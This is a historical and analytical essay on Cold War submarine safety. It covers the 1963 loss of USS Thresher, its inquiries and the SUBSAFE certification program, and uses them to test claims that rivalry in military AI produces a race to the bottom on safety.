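# Cold War nuclear submarine safety and the race to the bottom: SUBSAFE and the Soviet accident record

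## The race-to-the-bottom argument and the Cold War submarine race

A race to the bottom on safety is a competition in which each side cuts safety to avoid falling behind, leaving all sides less safe. Many writers on military artificial intelligence (AI) expect rival states to end up in one. Cold War nuclear submarines are a historical case for checking that expectation. From the 1950s until 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build them, in secrecy and with a technology new to both navies.

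The US and Soviet navies treated safety very differently. In April 1963 USS Thresher, the most advanced American attack submarine, sank with all 129 people aboard. About two months later the US Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, which certifies that a submarine can keep water out and surface if it floods. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the program. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, then responsible for its technical requirements, told Congress the same in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), adding that USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. Soviet submarines had many more serious accidents. A race to the bottom should have put downward pressure on safety in both navies, yet the US Navy raised its standard during the race.

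### Scharre's argument about military AI

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, makes the version of the argument most relevant to armed forces. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, denies that states are in an AI arms race in the strict sense, because military spending on AI was far too small. One estimate he cites put US military spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget. But he worries that fear of a rival will lead armed forces to put AI systems into service before they have finished testing them.

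Scharre starts by observing that militaries expect some accidents and weigh them against training, new equipment and the mission. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all kinds accounted for nearly 32 percent of deaths in the force. New technology makes matters worse because nobody knows its accident rate until people have used it for some time. Scharre thinks militaries might still manage this tolerably well on their own. When they face a competitor, though, commanders may accept a risk they would otherwise have refused, while the competitor's commanders reason in the same way.

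Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose tilting rotors let it take off like a helicopter and cruise like an airplane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000, an Osprey entered this state and crashed, killing 19 people. The case is good evidence that a military will skip tests to save time. It is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry, because in the remark Scharre quotes, the program manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign competitor.

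Scharre also describes pressures in the other direction. Militaries want weapons that work, and they often build equipment to tougher standards than commercial firms do, even when this reduces performance. He therefore writes only that a race "could" have this result. He says that militaries neither demand nor expect accident-free operations, but in a note he excepts the US submarine community, whose accident rate he calls extremely low thanks to procedures such as SUBSAFE. He adds that the Soviet and Russian submarine community has a much higher accident rate, but he cites only two press articles about Russian accidents, and calculating a rate also requires the number of submarines and their years in service. He does not ask why the US submarine force became an exception while it was racing the Soviet Union.

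### A rule for how much safety a state will buy

Whether racing lowers safety depends on a trade-off that one line can express. A state adds safety effort as long as

−p′(s) × L > d′(s) × V

Here s is safety effort, such as inspections, tests and extra strength in the design. The probability of a serious accident is p(s), and −p′(s) is how much it falls with a little more effort. L is the loss the state itself would suffer from the accident. Safety effort causes a delay d(s), and d′(s) is the extra delay from a little more effort. V is the value to the state of being ahead for one unit of time. The left side, −p′(s)L, is the expected loss that the extra effort avoids, and the right side, d′(s)V, is the value lost by arriving later. If each addition of effort helps less than the one before, the state adds effort until the two sides are equal.

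To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a new submarine has a 40 percent chance of a fatal accident if its navy does no safety work. Each month of safety work halves that chance and delays the boat by a month. Let L be 100 and V be 4 per month, in the same unit of value.

| Month of safety work | Accident probability afterwards | Expected loss avoided (L = 100) | Cost of delay (V = 4) |
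|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 10% | 10 | 4 |
| Third | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 2.5 | 4 |

The navy does three months of safety work and accepts a 5 percent risk. If a rival draws close, so that a month's lead is worth 12, only the first month of work is still worthwhile, and the risk the navy accepts rises to 20 percent. This rise in accepted risk under competition is a small example of the race to the bottom.

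The same arithmetic also shows how a navy can escape the race to the bottom. If L rises to 400, perhaps because the public and the legislature will punish the navy for a lost crew, the third month of inspection avoids an expected loss of 20 and is again worthwhile, even with V at 12. Reducing the delay from safety work has the same effect. If inspectors can work alongside the builders, so that a month's inspection delays the boat by only ten days, the value lost to delay falls back to 4 per month of inspection.

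An accident may also delay the navy. Suppose a sinking forces it to hold back its whole fleet for 30 months. L then includes 30 × V, so a more valuable lead raises both sides of the inequality. In the invented case, the third month of work delays the fleet by one month but cuts the accident probability by 5 points, which saves 1.5 months of expected idleness. That month is worthwhile however much the navy values being ahead. Even a state that cares only about speed therefore has a reason to work on safety, if accidents would slow it down enough.

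The rule simplifies formal work on the "safety-performance trade-off", much of it by the political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors. The closest model is in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Two states each start with some research capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, and better performance raises the chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability that this goes well. Otherwise a disaster strikes both states.

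The model depends mainly on decisiveness, meaning how surely a small lead in performance wins the race, and enmity, meaning how much a state loses if its rival wins. Higher enmity lowers safety throughout, and higher decisiveness usually does. When both sides know each other's capabilities, a close race is more dangerous. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader accepts an even chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.8, it takes no risk. In the simpler rule, a comfortable lead makes V small.

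The sinking of a submarine kills its crew and weakens its own navy, while the rival may even gain, so each navy bore most of the harm from its own carelessness. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assumes that a disaster hurts all states equally, as an escaped pathogen might. A race to the bottom should therefore be less likely with submarines than in the model, or than with a technology whose failures spread.

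Better safety technology does not guarantee safety either. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model by Trager and four co-authors, explains this by risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Competitors can use a safety improvement to increase performance and end up as exposed as before. A submarine builder with stronger steel, for example, can provide a wider safety margin at the old depth or keep the old margin at a greater depth.

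### Always, usually, or under certain conditions

People who say that racing lowers safety may mean claims of quite different strength, and a single counterexample does something different to each.

The strongest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument is that racing always lowers safety, which a single real counterexample would refute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to this version, stating that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments when speed provides decisive advantages." Because that claim is limited to decisive advantages, a defender can reply that a few months' lead in submarines never decided anything, so the American case falls outside it. That reply is fair, but it greatly narrows the claim, because few military technologies offer a more decisive advantage than a submarine armed with nuclear missiles.

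A more modest claim is that racing tends to lower safety, which one exception cannot refute. Testing this claim requires many races, and there have been few, so researchers have turned to laboratory experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The game ran for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it.

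Players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. Both results come from unplanned analyses of 338 participants. The effect of being ahead is fragile, since it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The planned comparison found that raising the maximum private risk from 60 to 90 percent did not change the share of unsafe choices, which is hard to explain if people weigh their own losses carefully. These results may not carry over to navies, which, unlike players in a short game, may have engineers to warn them and a legislature to answer to.

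In most of the formal models, racing lowers safety in some circumstances and does not change it in others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would end both. While the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, each firm keeps advancing whatever the other does. Once the risk is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too, and the outcome depends on how quickly each can see what the other is doing and how far it trusts the other to be rational. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable, but a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy cuts corners on safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which covers the question much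 more briefly, adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can also change the result.

A counterexample is most useful against the conditional claim because it helps identify the condition that mattered. The submarine case does this better than most because both navies were in the same race, so racing alone cannot explain why their safety records differ. But the two countries also differed in their politics, budgets, shipyards and reactor designs, and comparing one pair of navies cannot show how much each difference contributed. The comparison can refute the claim that racing always lowers safety and suggest which conditions to take seriously. The American exception does not refute Scharre's version, which says "could" and "may," but that version still needs an explanation of when racing does lower safety.

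### What the submarines were for and how the race ran

The US Department of Energy (2021) describes submarines before nuclear power as small surface ships that could submerge for short periods. Diesel engines need air, so underwater these boats ran on batteries that soon went flat. A reactor needs no air. It heats water to make steam, which drives the propeller and generates electricity, so a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for as long as its food and its crew's endurance last.

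*Undersea Espionage*, an encyclopedia article, describes the two main types of submarine in the American fleet. Attack submarines located and tracked Soviet submarines, with torpedoes as their principal weapon. Ballistic-missile submarines carried nuclear missiles and hid in the ocean so that an enemy could not hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack. Every missile submarine gave the other side a reason to build submarines that could find it. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003) traces how the attack submarine became the US Navy's main weapon against Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

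The US Navy commissioned the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, on September 30, 1954. Four years later Nautilus crossed the Arctic Ocean beneath the ice, where diesel-electric boats could not travel freely. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nautilus IV (SSN-571)* notes that the voyage meant American submarines could now reach Soviet waters that the ice had protected. The Soviet navy completed its first nuclear boat, K-3, in 1959, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *U.S. Navy Underwater Trailblazers*.

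Missile submarines followed almost at once. USS George Washington launched a Polaris ballistic missile on July 20, 1960, the first such launch from a submarine, and left on its first patrol on November 15, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The first Soviet nuclear missile submarine, K-19, entered service that same month with three missiles. The Soviet navy did not commission a boat with sixteen until 1967, when the United States had 41 missile submarines, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear submarine*. Soviet yards were building much faster by then. Noise also mattered, because submarines find each other mainly by listening, and Cote dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s.

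According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Soviet yards had produced 235 nuclear submarines by the end of 1991, and American yards 169. Including diesel boats, the Soviet Union had built almost 16 submarines a year since 1945, and the United States 4.6. The Soviet Union also built the world's largest and fastest submarines, the deepest-diving combat submarine, and several classes with titanium hulls.

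### Depth, flooding and the way back up

Sea pressure rises by 0.44 pounds per square inch with each foot of depth, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593)*. At 400 feet, every square inch of hull bears 176 pounds, more than three times the pressure at which a large fire hose delivers water. Each submarine therefore has a test depth, the greatest depth at which its navy lets it operate in peacetime. Its collapse depth, where the sea crushes the hull, is some way below that. The distance between the two is the safety margin if something goes wrong during a dive.

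Much of what can go wrong on a nuclear submarine starts in its pipes. The boat draws in seawater to cool its steam plant, so some pipes must withstand full sea pressure, and one broken joint can let water in. Shipyards test these pipes before the dive at one and a half times the pressure at test depth or more. But the hull shrinks slightly as the boat descends and the piping has to adjust, and only a real dive puts the whole ship under that strain. After an overhaul, the crew dives in stages of 50 to 100 feet, exposing the seawater systems to pressure in turn and inspecting them at each stop.

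By the standard formula for flow through an opening, a four-inch hole in a submarine at 400 feet admits about a quarter of a ton of water every second, and the flow doubles at four times that depth. The U.S. Navy account compares the stream from a quarter-inch gauge line at 400 feet to a fire hose. The incoming water makes the boat heavier, and the spray can short-circuit electrical equipment throughout the compartment. If the reactor's control circuits lose power or detect a fault, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. This shutdown protects the reactor but also cuts off the steam that turns the propeller.

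A flooding submarine badly needs its propeller. The quickest way to slow a leak is to rise to a shallower depth, where the pressure is lower, and a heavy boat with speed can point its bow up and drive itself there. Without speed, the crew must rely on an emergency blow, which forces high-pressure air into the ballast tanks, the large tanks that a submarine fills with seawater to dive. The air pushes the water out and makes the boat lighter.

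This remedy also becomes less effective with depth, because the air must push against the sea. At 400 feet the surrounding pressure is about thirteen times that at the surface, so a given charge of air drives out only a thirteenth as much water. The air in the tanks expands if the boat begins to rise, lifting it faster, but if the boat keeps sinking, the air compresses, water leaks in faster, and recovery becomes less likely with each foot.

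## The loss of USS Thresher in 1963

In the years before 1963, the US Navy behaved much as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts. It built deeper-diving submarines on shorter schedules, while the pipes, air systems and inspections that protected their crews did not keep pace. The Navy changed its approach only after Thresher sank with everyone aboard.

### A deeper boat on a shorter schedule

*U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, describes Thresher as the lead boat of the most advanced class of submarine built up to that time. One of its main advances was greater diving depth. The previous class of nuclear attack submarines, the Skipjacks, had a test depth of 700 feet. The Navy still withholds Thresher's test depth, but published estimates cited by a volunteer research team writing for the U.S. Naval Institute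 put it at 1,300 feet.

A stronger steel made the deeper hull possible, but the means of saving a flooded boat did not improve to match. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) reports that Thresher had about the same reserve buoyancy and store of compressed air as a Skipjack, despite its much greater test depth. The Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's ships, required enough air to empty all the ballast tanks twice at periscope depth, regardless of a boat's test depth.

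By the court's figures, a submarine at 700 feet could blow out 12.4 tons of water a minute. A two-inch hole at that depth would let in 7.9 tons a minute and a four-inch hole 31.7 tons. A real hole would admit less than these theoretical maximums, but a four-inch leak would still let water in faster than the air could force water out.

The schedule also reduced the time for finding such problems. Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, describes objections to the Navy's plan to start several boats of the class before the first had proved itself at sea. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, disliked the plan because engineers can correct a drawing much more easily than a half-built hull. At a meeting in January 1959, Captain Eugene Wilkinson, one of the few officers who had commanded a nuclear submarine, argued for building more Skipjacks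 while the Navy learned from Thresher. The chairman replied that the wider program was outside the scope of the meeting. In April 1960 the chief of naval operations gave Thresher the highest priority in submarine construction, because the new missile submarines would use the same technology. The Bureau then moved the first sea trials forward to November, knowing the boat would be incomplete. The builders missed that date, and the trials began the following April.

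Thresher later lost its favored position when missile submarines became the Navy's top priority, Yurso (2017) recalls in *Unraveling the Thresher's Story*. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which built Thresher, attack boats competed with missile submarines for workers and materials and usually lost. Over four years, the Navy's annual shipbuilding program grew from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while the limit on civilian staff at the Bureau's headquarters, which supervised the work, fell from 3,800 to 3,100.

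According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the Navy relaxed its standards largely because of political pressure to deploy new weapons quickly against the Soviet Union. That pressure explains much of the hurry, but the quality of work varied among yards that were under it. In June 1960 a Bureau engineer compared how Portsmouth and Electric Boat, a private yard in Connecticut, inspected hull welds. Electric Boat took good X-ray images and could match each one to a weld. Portsmouth's images were poorer, and when one showed a possible defect, inspectors usually could not tell which weld it came from.

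### Three thousand pipe joints

The greatest worry was the seawater piping. Shipyards joined much of it by silver brazing, in which a worker heats two fitted pipes until an alloy of silver and copper melts and flows into the gap between them. A well-made joint is strong, but a defective one can look the same from outside and pass a pressure test.

On November 30, 1960, a five-inch brazed joint failed on USS Barbel, another Portsmouth boat, near its test depth. The boat took on about 18 tons of water in the three minutes the crew needed to reach the surface. Investigators found that the yard had installed pipe of the wrong material. By the summer of 1962, brazed joints had failed seriously on six submarines, including Thresher itself. Rickover had already ordered welded joints for the seawater pipes in reactor compartments, where his authority was clear, but brazed joints remained elsewhere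 in the same submarines.

In early 1962, the Navy gained a better test, which used ultrasound to estimate how much of a joint had bonded. The Bureau required at least 40 percent. Electric Boat tested 115 of Thresher's joints before the Navy exploded charges near the submarine that June to see how it withstood shock. According to Duncan, the explosions broke 28 brazed joints, none of which had passed the ultrasonic test. However, the court found that six joints that Electric Boat had left in place despite substandard bonds survived the explosions.

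Thresher entered Portsmouth for an overhaul in July 1962. The yard expected the work to take about 35,000 days of labor over six months, but it took more than 100,000 over nearly nine months. Officers had agreed at the start to inspect the old brazed joints on a "not-to-delay" basis, so the yard would inspect as many as it could without holding up the boat. In August the Bureau called the matter urgent and told the yard to keep at least one ultrasonic team on the job throughout the overhaul.

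By November 29 the team had tested 145 joints, and 13.8 percent fell below the standard. Testing many more would have meant stripping insulation from the pipes. On December 4 the yard decided not to do so, and it told neither the Bureau nor any commander above Thresher's own captain about the results or the decision. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure, so the sum that Sullivan gave Congress in 2003 is:

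145 × 0.138 ≈ 20 substandard joints found

3,000 × 0.138 ≈ 414 substandard joints on the whole boat

This estimate is rough. Even if the team had chosen the 145 joints at random, the range would be about 250 to 580 substandard joints, and the team actually tested the ones that were easy to reach. A substandard joint was also not necessarily about to break. Still, the yard stopped testing when it had good reason to expect many more substandard joints.

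According to the papers that the U.S. Naval Institute's team studied, many of the officers involved, including the admiral in charge of the yard, believed that a joint was sound if it had survived more than 40 dives to test depth, the explosions and the yard's pressure tests. The Barbel accident should have weakened that belief, because Barbel had been at sea for 18 months when its joint failed. Portsmouth had also just tested 322 joints on USS Skipjack and rejected 22.5 percent, which it did not report to the Bureau either. When the court asked the yard's production officer whether that result had worried the managers about Thresher, he said he did not believe it had.

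Time's report that workers had installed a fifth of the hydraulic system's valves backwards is a weaker complaint against the yard. The court found that workers had reversed some valves, partly to allow testing and partly by mistake, but that the yard had corrected all of them before Thresher sailed.

### The dive of April 10

When Thresher went to sea, its captain, Lieutenant Commander John Harvey, and his second-in-command had been aboard only since January 1963, and neither had served on such a deep-diving submarine before. In March, Harvey stopped a dockside rehearsal after counting 456 deficiencies, 186 of which needed correction before he would consider the boat ready. When the rehearsal resumed, the crew took twenty minutes to isolate a simulated leak in the engine room.

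Harvey planned two deep dives, the first lasting two hours and the second six. The crew would stop to work the main seawater valves at half of test depth only on the second dive, although such valves sometimes jam under pressure after an overhaul. Two years earlier, on the night before Thresher's first sea trials, Rickover had discovered that the yard planned an equally casual descent. He had insisted on a descent in stages, with tests of the pipes, valves and pumps at each stop. The fleet's instructions for dives after an overhaul did not require valve tests on the way down.

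On the morning of April 10, Thresher was about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, in water 8,400 feet deep, with the rescue ship USS Skylark overhead. The 129 people aboard Thresher were its crew of 108, four other naval officers and 17 civilians from the shipyard and its contractors. The Navy's underwater listening network and Skylark's log give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:47 | Thresher reports by underwater telephone that it is starting its deep dive |
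| 8:53 | Thresher reports that it is proceeding to test depth |
| 9:10–9:11 | A noise, possibly air entering the ballast tanks |
| 9:11 | The pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water stop running at fast speed |
| 9:13 | Thresher reports "minor difficulties", an upward angle and an attempt to blow |
| 9:13–9:14 | A second noise, possibly another blow |
| 9:16–9:17 | Skylark hears two garbled messages, one apparently including "test depth" |
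| 9:18 | A noise like that of a collapsing hull |

Skylark's rescue chamber could reach only 850 feet.

### Flooding or an electrical failure

In the Navy's account, which Sullivan summarized for Congress, one or more brazed joints probably failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the leak. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. The crew tried an emergency blow, but ice blocked the air pipes, and the boat grew heavier and sank below its collapse depth.

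The court tested parts of this account. At Portsmouth, it had workers aim a jet of water at electronic equipment, at the pressure of Thresher's test depth, which produced great force, spray, fog and noise. On April 19, engineers blew air at full pressure through the ballast system of Thresher's sister ship, USS Tinosa, at the yard. Compressed air cools sharply when it expands through a narrow opening, and any moisture in it can freeze. On Tinosa, ice blocked and burst the strainers in the air valves within about thirty seconds. Manufacturers had added these strainers to keep dirt out, although the Bureau had not asked for them. According to a later U.S. Navy account, removing Thresher's strainers was among the jobs Portsmouth left undone to finish the boat. Thresher's crew may also have had no air to blow the ballast tanks for 10 to 50 seconds, because the main air tanks closed automatically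 when electrical power failed.

It is unclear whether the reactor's cooling pumps stopped at 9:11 or the crew switched them to slow speed. Stopping them would have shut down the reactor at once, while at slow speed the propeller could have kept turning. The court simulated both possibilities on a computer. With the reactor shut down at 9:11, the simulated boat had risen only about 100 feet by the time of the 9:13 message, and the court thought this version unlikely. It preferred one in which water began entering at about 9:09 through a hole a little over four inches wide, and the crew slowed the pumps, drove up to about 750 feet and then lost power. The court concluded that Thresher could have surfaced despite a break in almost any pipe aboard if the engines had run much longer.

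Some acoustic experts reject the flooding explanation. Cox reports that they argue water entering at such pressure would have made a very loud noise, and the recordings contain none. An electrical failure could have come first. The U.S. Naval Institute's team explains how this could shut down the reactor without a large leak. At fast speed, the cooling pumps needed more electricity than the battery could supply, so they depended on generators driven by the reactor's steam. If those generators stopped, the pumps stopped and the reactor shut down. Thresher would then have sunk if it was even slightly too heavy, whether from a small leak or poorly adjusted ballast.

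The absence of flooding noise is serious evidence against flooding, since the same recordings picked up what were probably the ballast tank blows and the hull's collapse. But it is not decisive, because it depends on an estimate of how loud a four-inch leak would have been. The court of inquiry favored flooding based on a simulation with several assumed inputs, and its members warned in their report that people might come to accept conjecture as fact.

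The court's papers, which the Navy began releasing in 2020 after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, have not settled the dispute. The U.S. Naval Institute's team has since studied some 1,700 pages of testimony and more than 100 exhibits, with parts redacted. The papers contain little evidence that could identify the first failure, but they help explain why the crew could not recover from it. Thresher ran its cooling pumps at fast speed because officers had decided in 1961, with Rickover's agreement, that the boat might need to accelerate quickly. At slow speed the battery could have kept the pumps going, but the submarine force learned of this advantage only after the sinking.

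The papers also concern what crews did after a reactor shutdown. Standard procedure cut off steam to the engines, although a reactor keeps producing heat for some time after its chain reaction stops. Rickover testified that this heat could make enough steam to surface a submarine. His office had already written a procedure for using the heat but had not approved it for general use. According to The Day's *Did flawed operational rules doom the Thresher?* (2020), Rickover reportedly let the first captain of USS George Washington use the procedure under certain conditions.

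Thresher had faults that would have been deadly whether the accident began with flooding or an electrical failure. It relied on a single source of power to climb from great depth, and its crew had orders to cut off the steam that remained after a reactor shutdown. Nobody had tested its backup air system with a full blow at depth, and the Tinosa trial is direct evidence that it would have failed. The hull reportedly held until about 450 feet below its specified collapse depth, so it was not the weak part.

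The lesson about pipe joints is less certain. Portsmouth's neglect of the joints is well documented, and a bad joint had already nearly sunk Barbel. But if Thresher had no large leak, welding every pipe might not have saved it. A reliable emergency blow would have improved the crew's chances in either case. The Navy could repair both the pipes and the air system without settling which explanation was right.

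### What the inquiries found

The court of inquiry first met on the evening of April 11, the day after the sinking. By early June it had heard 121 witnesses and produced 166 findings of fact, 55 opinions and 20 recommendations. (Sullivan told Congress there were 19 recommendations, but the released text lists 20.) One member, Rear Admiral Lawrence Daspit, had been a senior commander of the Atlantic submarine force during Thresher's overhaul and had been impatient to get the boat back. The court nevertheless criticized that command, the Bureau and the shipyard for not pressing the joint inspections.

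The court of inquiry's broader findings fit the pattern of reduced safety margins. Portsmouth was treating some specifications as "goals rather than requirements", and no organization in the Navy had sole responsibility for submarine safety. The court charged no individual with the loss. It attributed the shortcomings to rapid changes in materials, workmanship and operating conditions and to "the accelerated pace of the submarine program". It wrote that many of them would have gone unnoticed if Thresher had not sunk.

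A separate Thresher Design Appraisal Board reported on July 15, 1963, and recommended improvements in design, fabrication and testing. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, held closed hearings on June 26 and 27 and July 23 and returned to the subject on July 1, 1964. It published the testimony in 1965. Martin, a Navy captain who piloted a deep-diving craft in the search for the wreck, reports that Rear Admiral William Brockett, head of the Bureau of Ships, admitted at the hearings that the Navy had moved too fast and too far in offensive and defensive capabilities and that submarine safety had not kept pace.

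Rickover, the main speaker at the July 1963 hearing, had already testified to the court in closed session on April 29. In testimony quoted by Duncan, he told its members to view the sinking not solely as the failure of a particular joint, weld or system, but as "a consequence of the philosophy of design, construction and inspection" that naval shipbuilding had permitted. He suggested that the Navy, in its desire to advance, might have forsaken the fundamentals of good engineering. He proposed using welded seawater pipes in new boats and stopping yards from granting themselves exceptions from specifications, leaving that power to the Bureau alone.

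Rickover had made the same case before the accident. In early 1962 Portsmouth admitted that some X-ray images of Tinosa's pipe welds did not meet the standard, but argued that they were good enough to have revealed major defects. Rickover wrote to the Bureau that the yard should have to comply, because steam and seawater pipes mattered as much to a submarine's safety as the reactor did. The court's findings support his view that a standard is a minimum rather than something to approach as closely as time allows.

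Rickover's diagnosis also suited his interests. Duncan writes that he feared others would blame the reactor and saw the inquiry as a chance to extend his standards to the rest of the submarine. His account of bad shipbuilding omits decisions made in his own program, such as the slow approval of the procedure for using leftover steam. The chief of naval personnel told the court that Rickover accepted so few experienced diesel submarine officers for nuclear training that the fleet ran short of commanders. Because of that shortage, the Navy had moved Thresher's captain and second-in-command to other posts during the overhaul.

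### A depth limit for every submarine

The Navy acted before it had any of these reports. Immediately after the loss it restricted the depth of all its submarines, and by the time the court finished its work the limit was 500 feet. That was 200 feet shallower than the test depth of the older Skipjacks and well under half of Thresher's reported test depth. Within weeks the Navy also changed its emergency procedures so that crews could use the remaining steam after a reactor shutdown.

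The Navy had hurried Thresher into service to gain depth, but the depth limit it imposed six months after the Cuban missile crisis gave up much of that advantage across the fleet. The court recommended keeping the restriction on each submarine until the Navy had checked that boat for the probable causes of the sinking: flooding, loss of reactor power, poor emergency procedures and a weak air system. SUBSAFE became the Navy's way of judging whether each boat was fit to go deep again.

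## How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963. On December 20, within nine months of the accident, the Bureau of Ships issued the certification criterion, the first list of requirements a boat had to meet. It covered a submarine's design, its initial certification and the work of keeping that certification valid. According to Sullivan, the Navy changed the criterion 37 times before collecting the result in a manual in 1974. That manual was still the basis of the program when he testified in 2003.

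### A narrow aim

SUBSAFE offers "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull and seawater systems will keep water out and that the crew can recover if water gets in. A submarine with a valid certificate may conduct unrestricted operations, which means diving to its full test depth.

Other hazards lie outside the program. McKnight's *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (2019) quotes Sullivan telling Navy engineers, "It doesn't cover electrical hazards or shipboard fires." Other groups handle the rest, according to a joint NASA-Navy study of SUBSAFE (NASA, 2002). For example, a board of explosives specialists certifies weapons, and Naval Reactors, the office in charge of naval nuclear propulsion, writes and enforces the rules for reactors. If SUBSAFE covered every hazard, it would have no obvious stopping point, and its inspectors would have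 less time for flooding.

The SUBSAFE certification boundary includes the pressure hull and its supports, systems that contain seawater or are exposed to it, and the equipment a crew needs to recover from flooding. Diagrams in "boundary books" show this for each class of submarine. Anyone who works on a submarine must know whether a job falls inside the boundary.

The Navy can draw the certification boundary in the wrong place. In May 2002, USS Dolphin, a diesel-powered research submarine, was running on the surface in rough seas off San Diego when water came in and started fires. All 43 people aboard abandoned ship and survived. By the best estimate, Dolphin had about two minutes of buoyancy left. Sullivan describes the accident in *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a collection of recollections for the fiftieth anniversary of Thresher's loss. Dolphin used the same hatch for escape and for the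 engines' air supply, and relied on special drainage in the structure around it to keep water out. Over more than 35 years, the Navy had modified the boat and forgotten why such features mattered. After the accident, it extended the boat's certification boundary to include the drainage features.

New technology can also create a route to flooding or loss of control that is not on the old list. The Virginia class, which the Navy was building when Sullivan testified, uses computers to steer and dive. Engineers wrote ten rules for the software that affects critical functions, with an overarching rule that software must never be able to take control of the submarine from the crew. They then wrote a separate certification manual for the control system, modeled on the SUBSAFE manual.

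### What counts as evidence

The Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything inside the boundary. For a pipe, this means the drawings meet the requirements, the metal is the one the drawings specify, the workers joined it by the approved method, and the finished pipe passed its tests.

Each of these needs objective quality evidence. NASA defines this as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. A signed inspection form for a particular weld qualifies, but a manager's confidence in an experienced welder does not. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work without this evidence, however skilled the worker. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine.

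This rule can force a yard to redo sound work. But when inspection is the only way to tell good work from bad, as with Thresher's brazed joints, an unrecorded inspection is of little use to whoever must decide whether the boat may dive.

### One pipe joint, from purchase order to sea trial

Suppose Electric Boat is welding a joint in a seawater pipe for a new submarine, under the procedures that Sullivan and NASA described in 2002 and 2003. The boundary book places the pipe inside the SUBSAFE boundary, so the specification sets out the metal, the welding method and the tests.

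The yard writes these requirements into its purchase order. It audits its critical suppliers, and government inspectors visit selected ones. When the pipe and fitting arrive, inspectors check them again before they go into storage. At Portsmouth, which supplies certified material to other yards, these checks include three levels of material analysis, the most thorough of which is fully quantitative. Such a check can catch the kind of error that nearly sank USS Barbel, where the yard had used the wrong material. Before installation, workers can compare the markings on a part with a Navy database.

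The welder signs a form certifying that the work followed the requirements. An inspector examines the weld with X-rays or another nondestructive method and signs a second form. A third form records the pressure test. Independent reviewers then check the paperwork. The yard and the Supervisor of Shipbuilding, a Navy office that oversees private yards, each give the Navy a formal statement of compliance.

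A joint cannot be certified without its inspection form, even if the weld is perfect. If the form is lost, the yard could inspect the weld again and sign a new one. If the lost record identified the metal in the fitting, the yard would have to identify the metal another way, replace the fitting or ask for an exception. Losing a record therefore delays the yard, which gives it a reason to collect records as the work proceeds.

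Auditors look for such gaps in two ways. A certification audit covers one submarine at the end of construction or a major overhaul. On a new boat, the Supervisor of Shipbuilding audits each section as the yard finishes it. The SUBSAFE office at the Naval Sea Systems Command, the successor to the Bureau of Ships, may then audit the hull, valves and piping, and it carries out a final audit four to six weeks before the crew's dockside rehearsal.

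Auditors also pick a few critical components and trace each one to its origins. For the pipe joint, they would ask who made the weld, who inspected it, where those people's training records are, who witnessed the test and where the metal came from. They record every discrepancy on an "audit card", and the yard must resolve certain cards before the rehearsal begins.

A functional audit checks whether an organization's procedures can produce work fit to certify. The SUBSAFE office audits shipyards, engineering offices, the fleet and the command's own headquarters. Only Navy-approved organizations may do SUBSAFE work. Jess Schrum, who took charge of the SUBSAFE office in 1993, writes in *Lest We Forget* that the Navy first published the list of approved organizations in 1996 to close a loophole. According to Schrum, Electric Boat had been placing some work through a different government office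 to escape the Navy's oversight.

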